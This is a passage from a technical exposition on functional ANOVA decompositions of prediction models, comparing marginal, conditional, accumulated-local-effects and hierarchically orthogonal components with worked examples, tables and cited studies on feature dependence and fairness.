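The harm from extrapolation depends on the interactions in the model. If f is a sum of functions of single features, the substituted rows still contain combinations that never occur, but each function receives only values that its own feature takes in the data, so the unseen combinations do not affect the shape of the curves. If f contains interactions of at most two features, only unseen pairs of values matter, and three values that never occur together do no harm if each pair among them is common.

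### Averaging over a single reference point

The anchored decomposition, also called the baseline decomposition, fixes the features outside S at a reference point b:

F_S(x) = f(x_S, b_−S)

When the data consist of a single row b, each value of the partial dependence function F_S takes one prediction instead of a pass over the data. For f = x1x2, the resulting decomposition has the constant b1b2, the main effects b2(x1 − b1) and b1(x2 − b2), and the interaction (x1 − b1)(x2 − b2). The correlation r does not appear, because the feature distribution can affect the decomposition only through the choice of b.

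A Taylor series around b writes f as a sum of powers and products of the deviations x_i − b_i. Fumagalli and colleagues show that if f has such a series, the baseline component f_S is the sum of all the terms in which exactly the features in S appear.

The marginal components are the averages of the baseline components when each row of the data is used in turn as the reference point. For the product with means of 0, the main effect b2(x1 − b1) averages to x1 · 0 − r = −r, where the −r comes from the correlation between the reference points' coordinates, b1 and b2. The interaction (x1 − b1)(x2 − b2) averages to x1x2 + r, as before.

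A common shortcut uses the feature means as the single reference point. This gives the marginal components for multilinear predictors with independent features, as in the three-feature example, and Fumagalli and colleagues prove the same for linear predictors with dependent features. In other cases the shortcut can fail. For correlated features with mean 0, it gives x1x2 a constant of 0 and no main effects. For f = x1², where x1 has mean 0 and variance 1, it gives the main effect x1² instead of x1² − 1. The means may also not match any real applicant. For example, a feature that is 0 for half of the applicants and 1 for the other half has a mean of 0.5.

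### Removing a protected feature

A lender may have to ensure that its predictions do not depend on gender. Hiabu and colleagues propose training the model with gender included, decomposing it, and dropping every component that contains gender. The second form of the constraint implies that the remaining components add up to the average of f over gender with all other features fixed. Each applicant therefore receives the average of the model's predictions for a man and a woman with the applicant's other characteristics, weighted by the proportions of men and women in the population.

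Deleting the gender column and retraining can leave the effect of gender in place, because the new model can infer gender from the other columns. Hiabu and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated salaries. Men work 40 hours a week on average and women 30, and everyone earns one unit per hour, but men receive 20 units extra. They treat the difference due to hours as legitimate and the bonus as discrimination, so a fair model should leave a gap of about 10. With the full model, an ensemble of boosted trees, the gap between the median predictions for men and women was 29.79. Retraining without gender left it at 29.79, since hours revealed gender almost perfectly. Dropping the components involving gender from the full model reduced it to 10.57.

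The salary formula shows why. If half of the workers are men, averaging hours + 20 · male over gender gives hours + 10, so the only remaining difference between men and women is in their hours. On the *adult* dataset, which contains real records with an unknown causal structure, the gap was 0.13 for the full model, 0.07 after retraining and 0.05 after dropping the components.

The method has a causal interpretation if the data have a particular causal structure. Gender may influence the other features and the outcome, and the other features may influence the outcome, but nothing in the model may influence gender, and no hidden common cause may connect the variables. The average over gender then equals the expected outcome under an intervention that sets the other features to their given values regardless of gender. Hiabu and colleagues consider this structure realistic for many questions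 of fairness but acknowledge that the true structure is generally unknown. If a feature such as working hours is a result of discrimination, the method leaves that feature's effect in the predictions.

Extrapolation matters here as well. If hours predict gender almost perfectly, the data contain few people who work the hours typical of the other gender, but the average over gender includes the model's predictions for such people. The simulation came close to the right answer because the trees extrapolated sensibly. A lender with real data would have few cases on which to check whether its own model does the same.

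## The conditional decomposition and the choice between the two

The conditional decomposition averages the features outside S over their distribution given the features in S. Its value function is

F_S(x) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

In the bank's model, the value function of age at 25 is the average prediction for applicants who are 25, with the incomes and debts of 25-year-olds rather than those of the whole population. The components are computed from the value functions by the same alternating sums as before. Every value function has the same mean, f_0, so the means cancel in these sums and each component except the constant averages to zero over the data. Marginal components lack this property when features are dependent. But a conditional component need not average to zero over one of its features with the others held fixed, so the components can be correlated.

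### A feature the predictor does not use

Let f = x1, where x1 and x2 are standard normal with correlation r. For two such features, the average of one given the other is r times the other's value. The value functions are therefore F_0 = 0, F_1 = x1, F_2 = r x2 and F_12 = x1, which gives the components

f_1 = x1, f_2 = r x2, f_12 = x1 − x1 − r x2 = −r x2

The predictor ignores x2, but x2 has a main effect of r x2, which is the prediction that anyone who knows only x2 should expect. The decomposition also has an interaction component, −r x2, even though the two features do not interact and the component depends on x2 alone. Once x1 is known, x2 adds nothing, so this component removes the part that was counted twice. The components that contain an unused feature always sum to zero, because their sum is f minus the average of f given all the other features, and those features already determine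 f.

Features that the predictor does use also absorb the effects of features correlated with them. Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024), in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function*, take f = x1 + x2, where x2 is x1 plus independent noise and both x1 and the noise are standard normal. When x1 is higher by one, x2 is higher by one on average, so the conditional main effect of x1 is 2x1. The main effect of x2 is 1.5x2, and the interaction is −x1 − 0.5x2. They argue that a decomposition of an additive predictor should return the terms that were added, apart from constants, which the marginal decomposition does and the conditional one does not.

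But the marginal decomposition has oddities too. Iwasawa and Matsumori use partial dependence to decompose x1x2x3, with the same x1 and x2 and a third feature x3 that is independent of both and has mean 0. The interaction of x1 and x3 comes out as −x3, which does not depend on x1.

### The product of two correlated features

For f = x1x2, with standard normal features and correlation r, the average prediction given x1 is x1 · r x1 = r x1². The constant is r, as in the marginal decomposition, and the other components are

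f_1 = r(x1² − 1), f_2 = r(x2² − 1), f_12 = x1x2 − r x1² − r x2² + r

The partial dependence curve of x1 is flat, but the conditional main effect is a parabola. If r is positive, x1 and x2 tend to be high together or low together, and their product is large in both cases.

With r = 0.5, the constant and the conditional main effects together explain 60% of the variance of f. The best additive function explains 64%. The main effects explain less because x1² and x2² are correlated, so each main effect includes some variation that the other also accounts for. The two main effects and the interaction each have variance 0.5, for a total of 1.5, but the variance of f is 1.25. Each main effect has a covariance of −0.125 with the interaction. Bénard (2025) notes in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* that alternating sums of conditional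 expectations give hierarchically orthogonal components when the features are independent, but not in general.

### An experiment with rising correlation

Fumagalli and colleagues tested how far correlation can distort the picture. They drew four standard normal features, with the same correlation between every pair, and generated the outcome from

2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3

plus a little noise. The fourth feature, x4, plays no part. They fitted a linear model with the correct terms and explained its prediction at the point where all four features equal 1, using correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. They repeated this 30 times with different random seeds.

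The table gives the exact values for this function. A feature's full effect is the sum of all components that contain it. This sum equals the prediction minus the average prediction given the other three features.

| Quantity at (1, 1, 1, 1) | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal main effect of x1 or x2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Marginal main effect of x3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
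| Marginal main effect of x4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional main effect of x1, x2 or x3 | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Conditional main effect of x4 | 0 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Conditional full effect of x1 | 4 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Conditional full effect of x4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the main effect of the irrelevant feature is almost as large as the others, and Fumagalli and colleagues describe all four as equally high. The four main effects add up to about 25.9, but the prediction exceeds the average by only 7.1, so the interactions must contribute about −18.8. Most of that corrects for overlap and has little to do with the products in the formula.

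The full effects correctly assign zero to x4, but they understate x1, which gets only 0.14 because the other three features determine its value almost exactly. At high correlation, every feature looks important by its conditional main effect and unimportant by its full effect, so relying on either alone would be a mistake.

### Estimating conditional averages

A marginal average can be computed from the rows of the dataset alone, but a conditional average requires the distribution of the remaining features given the values of those in S. This distribution is different for every set S, and Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) count 2^d such distributions in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

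The obvious estimate is the average prediction over all rows that match the case on S. With continuous features, the only matching row is often the case itself. Even with ten binary features in S, a dataset of 10,000 rows has an average of about ten per combination, and rare combinations have none. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note that the empirical distribution often gives zero probability to plausible cases even in large samples. One remedy is to include rows that are similar on S as well as those that match exactly, which requires a measure of similarity.

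Another is to assume a shape for the distribution. If the features are jointly normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the features outside S have the conditional mean

E[X_−S | X_S = x_S] = μ_−S + Σ_−S,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

where Σ_S,S contains the covariances among the features in S and Σ_−S,S those between the other features and S. For two standard normal features this is simply r x1. If f is linear, putting these means into f gives F_S exactly. Otherwise, one draws values from the conditional normal distribution and averages the predictions. A Gaussian copula relaxes the assumption: it rescales each feature to a normal shape using its ranks, models the correlations on that scale and converts the draws back.

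Both models can miss dependence that correlations do not show. Kumar and colleagues mention a dataset with the engineered feature x3 = x1x2. If x1 and x2 are independent with mean 0, x3 is uncorrelated with each of them, so a normal model would treat it as independent of both and estimate its mean as 0 even when x1 and x2 are known and its value is therefore x1x2.

More flexible methods learn the conditional distribution from the data. Chen and colleagues cite work by Frye and others that does this with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress cases and reconstruct them. One can also avoid estimating the distribution by training a surrogate model to predict the output of f from the features in S alone. This works because F_S is the best approximation of f from those features. The surrogate's fitting error can be mistaken for a property of f.

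A similar shortcut is to retrain the same kind of model on the features in S to predict the true outcome. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, simulate a case where this fails. Genes influence the state of a disease, and the outcome depends on the square of the disease state. A model retrained without the disease state, with only a linear term for the genes, cannot represent their curved effect on the outcome. Averaging the original model's predictions over the conditional distribution preserves that effect.

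The original TreeSHAP algorithm for tree ensembles falls between the two versions. It estimates conditional averages from the proportion of training rows that reach each leaf. Kumar and colleagues point out that the trees contain no information about features they never use, so the algorithm cannot give those features any credit. For f = x1, it would give x2 zero credit, whereas the exact conditional main effect of x2 is r x2.

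### The argument for marginal averaging

The dispute grew out of SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. They defined it with conditional averages but computed it with marginal ones, justifying this by assuming independent features. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the marginal approximation was right and the conditional definition was wrong, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating conditional averages more accurately were making it worse.

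Their argument is causal. A predictor is a device whose inputs cause its output. They distinguish the true features of a person from the values entered into the device, which are normally the same but need not be. Anyone with access to the bank's model can type in a different income and leave the other fields alone. If we set the inputs in S to fixed values and let the rest vary as usual, the average output is

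E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_−S)]

where Y is the output and do(...), a notation from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, marks values that someone has set rather than observed. The right-hand side is partial dependence. The equation requires no knowledge of how income and debts affect each other in the world, because the only causes in it are the inputs of the model.

Janzing and colleagues give the example f = x1, where x1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability and x2 is always identical to it. If x1 is 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. Under conditional averaging, x1 and x2 each get a SHAP value of 0.25, although changing x2 never changes the output. Under marginal averaging, x1 gets the whole 0.5.

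### The argument for conditional averaging

Conditional averages avoid extrapolation because they use only combinations of features that occur. This holds only to the extent that the estimated conditional distribution is accurate, since a poor estimate also produces unrealistic combinations.

Its defenders also dispute that an unused feature should always get zero. Kumar and colleagues connect conditional averaging to the view of Adler and others that a feature's influence includes any information the other features carry about it. The standard example is redlining, in which lenders treat races differently by treating neighborhoods differently, without recording race. In the simulated salaries described earlier, a model retrained without gender still predicted much higher pay for men than for women. Gender's marginal component in that model is zero, but its conditional main effect shows the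 gap because it is the difference between each gender's average prediction and the overall average.

Chen and colleagues, for example, used health survey records of 25,535 people to fit a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, but when they included it among the features to be explained, conditional averaging gave it credit and reduced the credit of the other features. This is useful to an auditor looking for proxies, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis could also find them.

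In clinical genomics, van de Wiel and colleagues prefer conditional averages because genes often seem to add little to a model that already contains the disease state. The disease state carries much of the same information, so removing the genes can have little effect on the model's performance even if they are relevant to the disease. The researchers also want to credit genes for effects that pass through the disease state, which requires modeling how the two are related.

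### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither version is right in general. In their terms, marginal averaging is "true to the model" and conditional averaging is "true to the data". They support this with two experiments, one favoring each version.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the lender LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their means. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The design almost guarantees this result. In a linear model with coefficients β_i and feature means μ_i, the marginal SHAP value of x_i is β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is exactly how much the log odds fall when x_i is replaced by its mean. The experiment confirms that marginal values describe what happens when someone edits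 the inputs, but not that a real applicant could make the same changes.

For the second, they took gene activity measurements from patients with leukemia, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. Ranking genes by their average absolute SHAP value recovered more of the 40 with conditional averaging, because a gene that the lasso had dropped could still get credit through correlated genes that it had kept.

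The advantage depended on the model. An elastic net, which tends to spread its coefficients over correlated features, did about as well with marginal averaging. Tuning and fitting it took seconds, while estimating the conditional averages took six hours on a laptop. If the aim is to learn about the genes, choosing a better model may therefore make the slower conditional averaging unnecessary.

The phrase "true to the data" can also mislead. Both versions average the same function f, and neither uses the outcome y. The conditional components are faithful to the relations among the features, but if f misrepresents how the features relate to the outcome, the components will too. Langbein and colleagues still use the two labels in 2026, and say the choice depends on whether the main interest is in the model or the data.

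### The argument against both

Kumar and colleagues argue that neither average solves the problem. Marginal averaging makes the explanation depend on how the model behaves at unrealistic points. For example, with the engineered feature x3 = x1x2, almost every row the method creates violates the equation. Conditional averaging avoids this but requires a lot of extra modeling, and its results depend on which features one includes.

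They demonstrate this dependence by adding an exact copy of a feature. Take f = x1x2, where the features are independent with mean 0, and the case x1 = x2 = 1. The only nonzero component is the interaction, which is 1, and SHAP splits it equally, so each feature gets 1/2. Now add x3, an exact copy of x2. The pair x1 and x2 has a component of 1, the pair x1 and x3 also has a component of 1, and the three features together have a component of −1 to correct for the repetition. Splitting each equally among its features gives x1

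1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3

and leaves 1/6 each for x2 and x3. No prediction has changed, but x1 now looks twice as important as x2 and its copy combined. Two auditors who disagree about whether to list a duplicate column would reach different conclusions about the same model.

This objection is strong against ranking features by their conditional shares. It is weaker against the value functions themselves, because the average prediction given x1, or given x1 and x2, is the same with or without the copy. The problem arises when someone divides the information that several features share and reports each part as if it belonged to one feature.

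The two versions suit different questions. Marginal components describe how the model's output would change, on average, if someone entered a different value for a feature and left the other inputs alone. Conditional components describe how the expected prediction changes when someone learns a feature's value for a real case. A developer checking whether the bank's model uses postcode needs the marginal components, while a regulator asking whether people in some postcodes receive worse predictions needs the conditional ones. Neither is enough for an applicant who wants to know what would happen after a real increase in income, because a higher income may also reduce debts, and predicting that requires a causal model of the applicant's finances.

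### Accumulated local effects

Another method keeps to realistic inputs without mixing in the effects of correlated features. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed averaging changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. For a feature x_i, the accumulated local effect is

f_i(x_i) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x_i | X_i = z] dz − c

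where the integral runs from the lowest value of the feature up to x_i, and the constant c makes the curve average to zero over the data. The derivative ∂f/∂x_i is the local effect, the rate at which the prediction changes when only x_i changes. The formula averages it over the cases that have x_i = z and then adds up these average slopes along the range of the feature.

In practice, one cuts the range of x_i into K intervals with about the same number of rows in each. For each row, one predicts with x_i set to the upper end of its interval and again with x_i set to the lower end, keeping the other features fixed, and subtracts the second prediction from the first. Averaging these differences within each interval and adding up the averages from left to right gives the curve. The method doesn't require a derivative, so it also works for trees.

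The four rows used earlier for partial dependence, (−2, −1), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (2, 1), show the calculation for f = x1x2. With two intervals, from −2 to 0 and from 0 to 2, moving x1 across its interval changes the prediction by 2x2. The changes are −2 and −4 in the left interval, with an average of −3, and 4 and 2 in the right one, with an average of 3. Before centering, the curve therefore falls from 0 to −3 and rises back to 0, whereas the partial dependence curve was flat.

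The differences remove the influence of correlated features. If f = x1 + x2², changing x1 within a row leaves x2² as it was, so it cancels and the curve for x1 is a straight line with slope 1. The conditional average given x1 would add the average of x2² at that x1. Apley tested this predictor on 200 points scattered closely around the line x2 = x1. With a regression tree of 100 leaves, the curves of accumulated local effects were close to the true line and parabola. The conditional averages for the two features looked nearly the same, each a mixture of both effects, and partial dependence was distorted by the tree's predictions in regions without data. In 50 repetitions with a neural network and noisy outcomes, the accumulated curves were close to the truth every time, while partial dependence was often too inaccurate to be of use. (Readers of this literature should know that Apley calls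 the plots of conditional averages "marginal plots".)

The method also takes little compute. A curve needs two predictions per row regardless of the number of intervals, so 10,000 rows require 20,000 predictions, compared with 500,000 for a partial dependence curve with 50 points. For a pair of features, the method computes the difference of differences across small rectangles, which is f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) in the notation for binary features. It adds these up and then removes the accumulated main effects of the result. Iwasawa and Matsumori show that continuing in this way gives a full decomposition, and that decomposing any of its components again returns only that component.

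The table compares the three methods for standard normal features with correlation r.

| Predictor | Component | Marginal | Conditional | Accumulated local effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x1 | x1 | x1 | x1 |
| x1 | x2 | 0 | r x2 | 0 |
| x1 | x1, x2 | 0 | −r x2 | 0 |
| x1x2 | x1 | −r | r(x1² − 1) | ½r(x1² − 1) |
| x1x2 | x2 | −r | r(x2² − 1) | ½r(x2² − 1) |
| x1x2 | x1, x2 | x1x2 + r | x1x2 − r x1² − r x2² + r | x1x2 − ½r x1² − ½r x2² |

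The factor ½ comes from integrating the average slope r z. The 2016 version of Apley's paper omits this factor. For the predictor x1, the method agrees with the marginal decomposition. For the product, its main effects have the same shape as the conditional ones but are half the size.

The last rows also show where the method becomes hard to interpret. For any single case, x1x2 is a straight line in x1 with slope x2. The accumulated curve is a parabola because it joins slopes from different groups of cases, negative on the left and positive on the right when r is positive. The height difference between two distant points on the curve therefore need not equal the effect of that change in x1 for any case. Apley accepts that with strong interactions and dependent features it is unclear whether main effects mean much, and advises against reading them without the interaction.

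The analyst also has to choose the intervals. Wide intervals bring back some extrapolation, and narrow ones contain too few rows for a stable average. Features without a natural order, such as occupation, need one chosen for them so that their values have neighbors. The variances of the components also do not sum to the variance of the predictor. For x1x2 with r = 0.5, they add up to about 0.81, while the predictor has a variance of 1.25.

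## Keeping main effects and interactions uncorrelated when features are dependent

Marginal components depend on predictions for combinations of feature values that may never occur, and conditional components can attribute an effect to a feature that the predictor does not use. The hierarchically orthogonal decomposition avoids both problems. It defines the components by a property they must have rather than by a way of averaging, so finding them requires solving equations.

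### The constraint

Each component must be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its features. In symbols,

E[f_S(X_S) · g(X_T)] = 0

for every set T strictly inside S and every function g of the features in T with finite variance. Since g can be a constant, every component except f_0 has mean zero. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, write the same constraint one feature at a time:

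E[f_S | X_S∖i] = 0 for every feature i in S

where S∖i is the set S without i. For someone who knows all the features in S but one, the component is zero on average. When the features are independent, this is the earlier rule that a component averages to zero over each of its own features.

The constraint goes back to Stone. Ferrere and colleagues credit Huang with making it explicit in 1998. Hooker restated it in 2007 as the optimization problem of finding, among all collections of functions that satisfy the constraint, the one whose sum has the smallest mean squared difference from f.

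The constraint applies only to nested sets of features. The interaction f_12 is uncorrelated with f_1 and f_2, but f_1 may be correlated with f_2, and f_12 with f_3 or f_13. The constraint has to allow this because the natural main effects of a predictor such as x1 + x2 are x1 and x2, which are correlated whenever the features are.

If f = x1 and x1 has mean 0, setting f_1 = x1 and every other component to zero satisfies the constraint, however strongly x1 and x2 are correlated. More generally, Bénard states that a component is zero whenever f can be written with lower-order terms alone. The decomposition therefore recovers the terms of an additive predictor, up to constants, and assigns nothing to a postcode that the bank's model never uses.

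### Why conditional averages are not enough

For two features, averaging the expansion given x1 removes the interaction and leaves

E[f | x1] = f_0 + f_1(x1) + E[f_2(x2) | x1]

When the features are independent, the last term is zero, so subtracting f_0 from the average prediction gives the main effect. When they are dependent, the average also includes the expected main effect of x2 given x1, which the conditional decomposition counts as part of the main effect of x1. Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that the alternating sums of conditional expectations give the hierarchically orthogonal components if and only if the features are independent.

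The two main effects therefore have to be found together, from two equations:

f_1(x1) + E[f_2(x2) | x1] = E[f | x1] − f_0

f_2(x2) + E[f_1(x1) | x2] = E[f | x2] − f_0

The interaction is then f minus the constant and the main effects. With d features, each subset of features has one such equation, and each equation generally involves components from the others.

### The product of two correlated features

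Take f = x1x2 again, with standard normal features and correlation r. The constant is r, and the average prediction given x1 is r x1², so the right-hand sides are r(x1² − 1) and r(x2² − 1). This suggests trying f_1 = a(x1² − 1) and f_2 = a(x2² − 1) for some number a. Given x1, the average of x2² is 1 − r² + r²x1², so the average of f_2 is ar²(x1² − 1). Both equations then become a + ar² = r, which gives

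a = r/(1 + r²)

With r = 0.5, a is 0.4, and the components are

f_0 = 0.5, f_1 = 0.4(x1² − 1), f_2 = 0.4(x2² − 1), f_12 = x1x2 − 0.4x1² − 0.4x2² + 0.3

We can check the constraint by averaging the interaction given x1. The result is 0.5x1² − 0.4x1² − 0.4(0.75 + 0.25x1²) + 0.3, which is zero for every x1.

When no such guess is available, one can solve the equations alternately, as Chastaing and colleagues do. One starts with f_2 = 0, solves the equation for f_1, uses the result to solve for f_2, and repeats. In this example the coefficient goes from 0.5 to 0.375, 0.406 and 0.398, approaching 0.4. Each step multiplies the error by −r², so convergence is fast here but slow when r is close to 1.

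Geometrically, x1² − 1 and x2² − 1 are two arrows of equal length, and the cosine of the angle between them is their correlation, r² = 0.25. The additive part of f is 0.4 of one arrow plus 0.4 of the other. Dropping a perpendicular onto the first arrow gives 0.4 + 0.4 · 0.25 = 0.5, the coefficient in the conditional decomposition. An oblique projection, which moves parallel to the second arrow instead, gives 0.4. Il Idrissi and colleagues show that the alternating sums remain valid if one replaces each conditional expectation E[f | X_T] with the oblique projection that keeps the components of T and its subsets and deletes all the others. This characterizes the components but does not give a way to compute them, because the projection depends on them.

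The table compares the three versions for the product.

| | Marginal | Conditional | Hierarchically orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | r | r | r |
| Main effect of x1 | −r | r(x1² − 1) | a(x1² − 1) |
| Main effect of x2 | −r | r(x2² − 1) | a(x2² − 1) |
| Interaction | x1x2 + r | x1x2 − r x1² − r x2² + r | x1x2 − a x1² − a x2² + 2a − r |
| Variance of each main effect, r = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
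| Variance of the interaction, r = 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Sum of the variances (f has 1.25) | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.09 |

At r = 0.5, the constant and the main effects in the last column add up to the best additive approximation of f, 0.4x1² + 0.4x2² − 0.3. This always holds with two features, because the interaction is uncorrelated with every additive function, but it can fail with three. Let x1 and x2 be independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1, and let x3 equal x1x2 in 75% of cases and −x1x2 in the rest. The predictor x1x2 then consists only of an interaction between x1 and x2, but the additive function 0.5x3 explains a quarter of its variance. The decomposition assigns x3 no effect because the predictor does not use it.

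### Dividing up the variance

For r = 0.5, each main effect has variance 0.16 · 2 = 0.32. Their covariance is 0.16 · 2r² = 0.08, which enters the variance of f twice. The interaction has variance 0.45 and is uncorrelated with both. The total is

0.32 + 0.32 + 0.16 + 0.45 = 1.25

The covariance belongs to both main effects. Chastaing and colleagues give each component its own variance plus its covariances with all the other components, divided by the variance of f. This is the same as

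share of S = Cov(f_S, f) / Var(f)

and the shares always add up to 1. Each main effect of the product gets (0.32 + 0.08)/1.25 = 32%, and the interaction gets 36%.

The quadratic main effects are easy to overlook. Chastaing and colleagues test their method on x1 + x2 + x1x2 with correlated features drawn from a mixture of normal distributions. They give the exact main effects as x1 and x2, and the interaction as x1x2 minus its mean. But the average of x1x2 given x1 changes with x1, so this interaction violates the constraint. Moving the part that can be predicted from either feature alone into the main effects reduces the interaction's variance, so its true share of the total variance must be below the 22% they calculated. Their estimate from simulated data was 17%.

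A covariance share can be negative. Let f = x1 + 2x2, where the features are standard normal with correlation −0.75. The components are x1 and 2x2, and the variance of f is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2. The covariance of the components is −1.5, so the share of x1 is (1 − 1.5)/2 = −25% and the share of x2 is (4 − 1.5)/2 = 125%. The share of x1 is negative even though f increases with x1 when x2 is fixed, because cases with a high x1 usually have a low x2, which has twice the coefficient, so their predictions tend to be low.

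Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, object that a feature the predictor ignores gets a share of zero and would therefore rank above x1, whose share is negative. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) repeats the objection. The objection rules out using these shares to rank features, but it does not affect the components. The negative share is still informative if its two parts are reported separately, with 50% from x1's own variance and −75% from its covariance with 2x2.

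Il Idrissi and colleagues make this separation in their sensitivity indices. They call the variance of a component its structural contribution and the sum of its covariances with other components its correlative contribution. They also define a pure interaction effect and a dependence effect. For the pure interaction effect, they imagine a population in which the features are independent but each keeps its own distribution. The effect is the component's share of the variance in that population, multiplied by the actual variance of f. The dependence effect is the variance of the difference between the component and the orthogonal projection of f onto the functions allowed for that component. For x1 in the product, this difference is 0.5(x1² − 1) − 0.4(x1² − 1), which has variance 0.02.

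| Component of x1x2, r = 0.5 | Structural | Correlative | Covariance share | Pure interaction effect | Dependence effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 32% | 0 | 0.02 |
| x2 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 32% | 0 | 0.02 |
| x1, x2 | 0.45 | 0 | 36% | 1.25 | 0 |
| Total | 1.09 | 0.16 | 100% | 1.25 | 0.04 |

The pure interaction effect assigns all the variance of x1x2 to the pair, because x1x2 has no main effects when the features are independent with mean 0. It also reintroduces extrapolation, because the imaginary population contains combinations of feature values that the real one may lack.

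### When a unique split exists

Suppose that a predictor of two features had two different splits that both satisfied the constraint. Their difference would be a split of the zero function, g_0 + g_1 + g_2 + g_12 = 0. The interaction g_12 is uncorrelated with the other three terms, but these add up to −g_12, so g_12 must be zero. Taking averages shows that g_0 is zero too. What remains is

g_1(x1) = −g_2(x2)

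Two pairs of main effects with the same sum can differ by more than a constant only if some non-constant function of x1 alone equals a function of x2 alone in every case. If x2 is a copy of x1, many functions meet this condition, and we can move any of them from one main effect to the other without changing the sum. Uniqueness therefore requires that the features share no such function.

Features that are nearly copies of each other cause a milder form of the same problem. If two standard normal features have correlation 0.99, the predictor x1 − x2 has a variance of only 0.02, although each of its main effects has variance 1. Proving that every predictor has a split requires limiting how far components can cancel in this way, and the conditions in the literature all serve that purpose.

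Stone and Hooker assumed that each feature has a bounded range and that the joint density lies between two positive constants for every combination of values within those ranges. Chastaing and colleagues relaxed this. For every division of the features into two groups, they require the joint density to be at least some fixed fraction M of the product of the two groups' densities. With two features, this means the population is a mixture in which a fraction M of the cases have independent features, while the rest can be dependent in any way that preserves each feature's own distribution. They prove that the mean square of a sum of components is then at least a fixed fraction of the sum of their mean squares, so the sum can be zero only if every component is zero.

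Owen and Prieur point out that this condition is restrictive. It fails if the features' distribution has a hole, meaning a combination of values that never occurs even though each value occurs separately. One of their examples is a pair of features spread evenly over the triangle where x1 is at most x2. Years in employment and age would have a similar hole, since years in employment can't exceed age. The condition also fails for correlated normal features. With r = 0.5, the joint density at (3, −3) is about one seven-thousandth of the product of the separate densities, and the ratio falls toward zero further out.

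The split of x1x2 above satisfies the constraint exactly for correlated normal features. Owen and Prieur conclude that the decomposition is unavailable for such features, but the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The split is also unique. For two normal features with correlation r, the correlation between a function of x1 and a function of x2 is at most |r| in absolute value, so g_1(x1) = −g_2(x2) only if both are zero or the features determine each other.

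Il Idrissi and colleagues replace the density condition with two assumptions that cover this case. The first, the absence of perfect functional dependence, requires that any quantity one can calculate from each of two groups of features separately can also be calculated from the features they share. This rules out copies and engineered features such as a debt-to-income ratio listed beside debts and income. The second, non-degenerate stochastic dependence, requires a certain matrix to be positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. The matrix has a row and a column for each subset of the features, and ones on the diagonal. Each other entry is minus the largest correlation between functions of the two subsets after removing what they share. For two normal features, this assumption holds whenever |r| is less than 1.

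They consider both assumptions reasonable, but the matrix condition becomes stricter as the number of features grows. If every pair of d normal features has the same positive correlation c, the part of the matrix for single features has the eigenvalue 1 − (d − 1)c. The condition therefore fails once c reaches 0.5 for three features or about 0.11 for ten. It also excludes some cases that the density conditions cover. For example, three binary features with pairwise correlations of 0.6 violate it, but if all eight combinations of their values can occur, the condition of Chastaing and colleagues holds and the split is unique.

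### An explicit basis

These results show that the components exist but do not give a formula for them. Ferrere and colleagues gave a formula in 2026, first for categorical features and then for continuous ones. They divide by the density to build functions that automatically satisfy the constraint.

For example, suppose two coins, x1 and x2, each take the value 0 or 1 and are equal with probability 3/4, so that (0, 0) and (1, 1) have probability 3/8 each and (0, 1) and (1, 0) have probability 1/8 each. Start with a function that is +1 when the coins agree and −1 when they differ, and divide it by the probability of each combination. The resulting function is 8/3 when they agree and −8 when they differ. Given x1 = 1, the coins agree with probability 3/4, so the function's average is 3/4 · 8/3 − 1/4 · 8 = 0. Its average is also 0 given any other value of either coin, because the division cancels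 the probabilities.

Every possible interaction of the two coins is a multiple of this function. We can find the multiple for f = x1x2, the logical AND, by comparing f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), which main effects do not change, with the same sum for the function. The sum is 1 for f and 64/3 for the function, so the interaction is 3/64 times the function: 1/8 when the coins agree and −3/8 when they differ. The constant is 3/8, and each main effect is 1/4 at 1 and −1/4 at 0. The interaction accounts for 20% of the variance, compared with a third for independent fair coins. Il Idrissi and colleagues had solved the case of two binary features as a system of 13 equations in 13 unknowns, using symbolic algebra software.

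Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, extend the construction to any number of categories. They find the coefficients by solving a linear system, which is practical for all interactions at once when there are up to about 10,000 combinations of categories. The solution is unique if every combination can occur. When some never occur, there are more functions than needed and the analyst must choose among them. Ferrere and colleagues recommend favoring low-order interactions.

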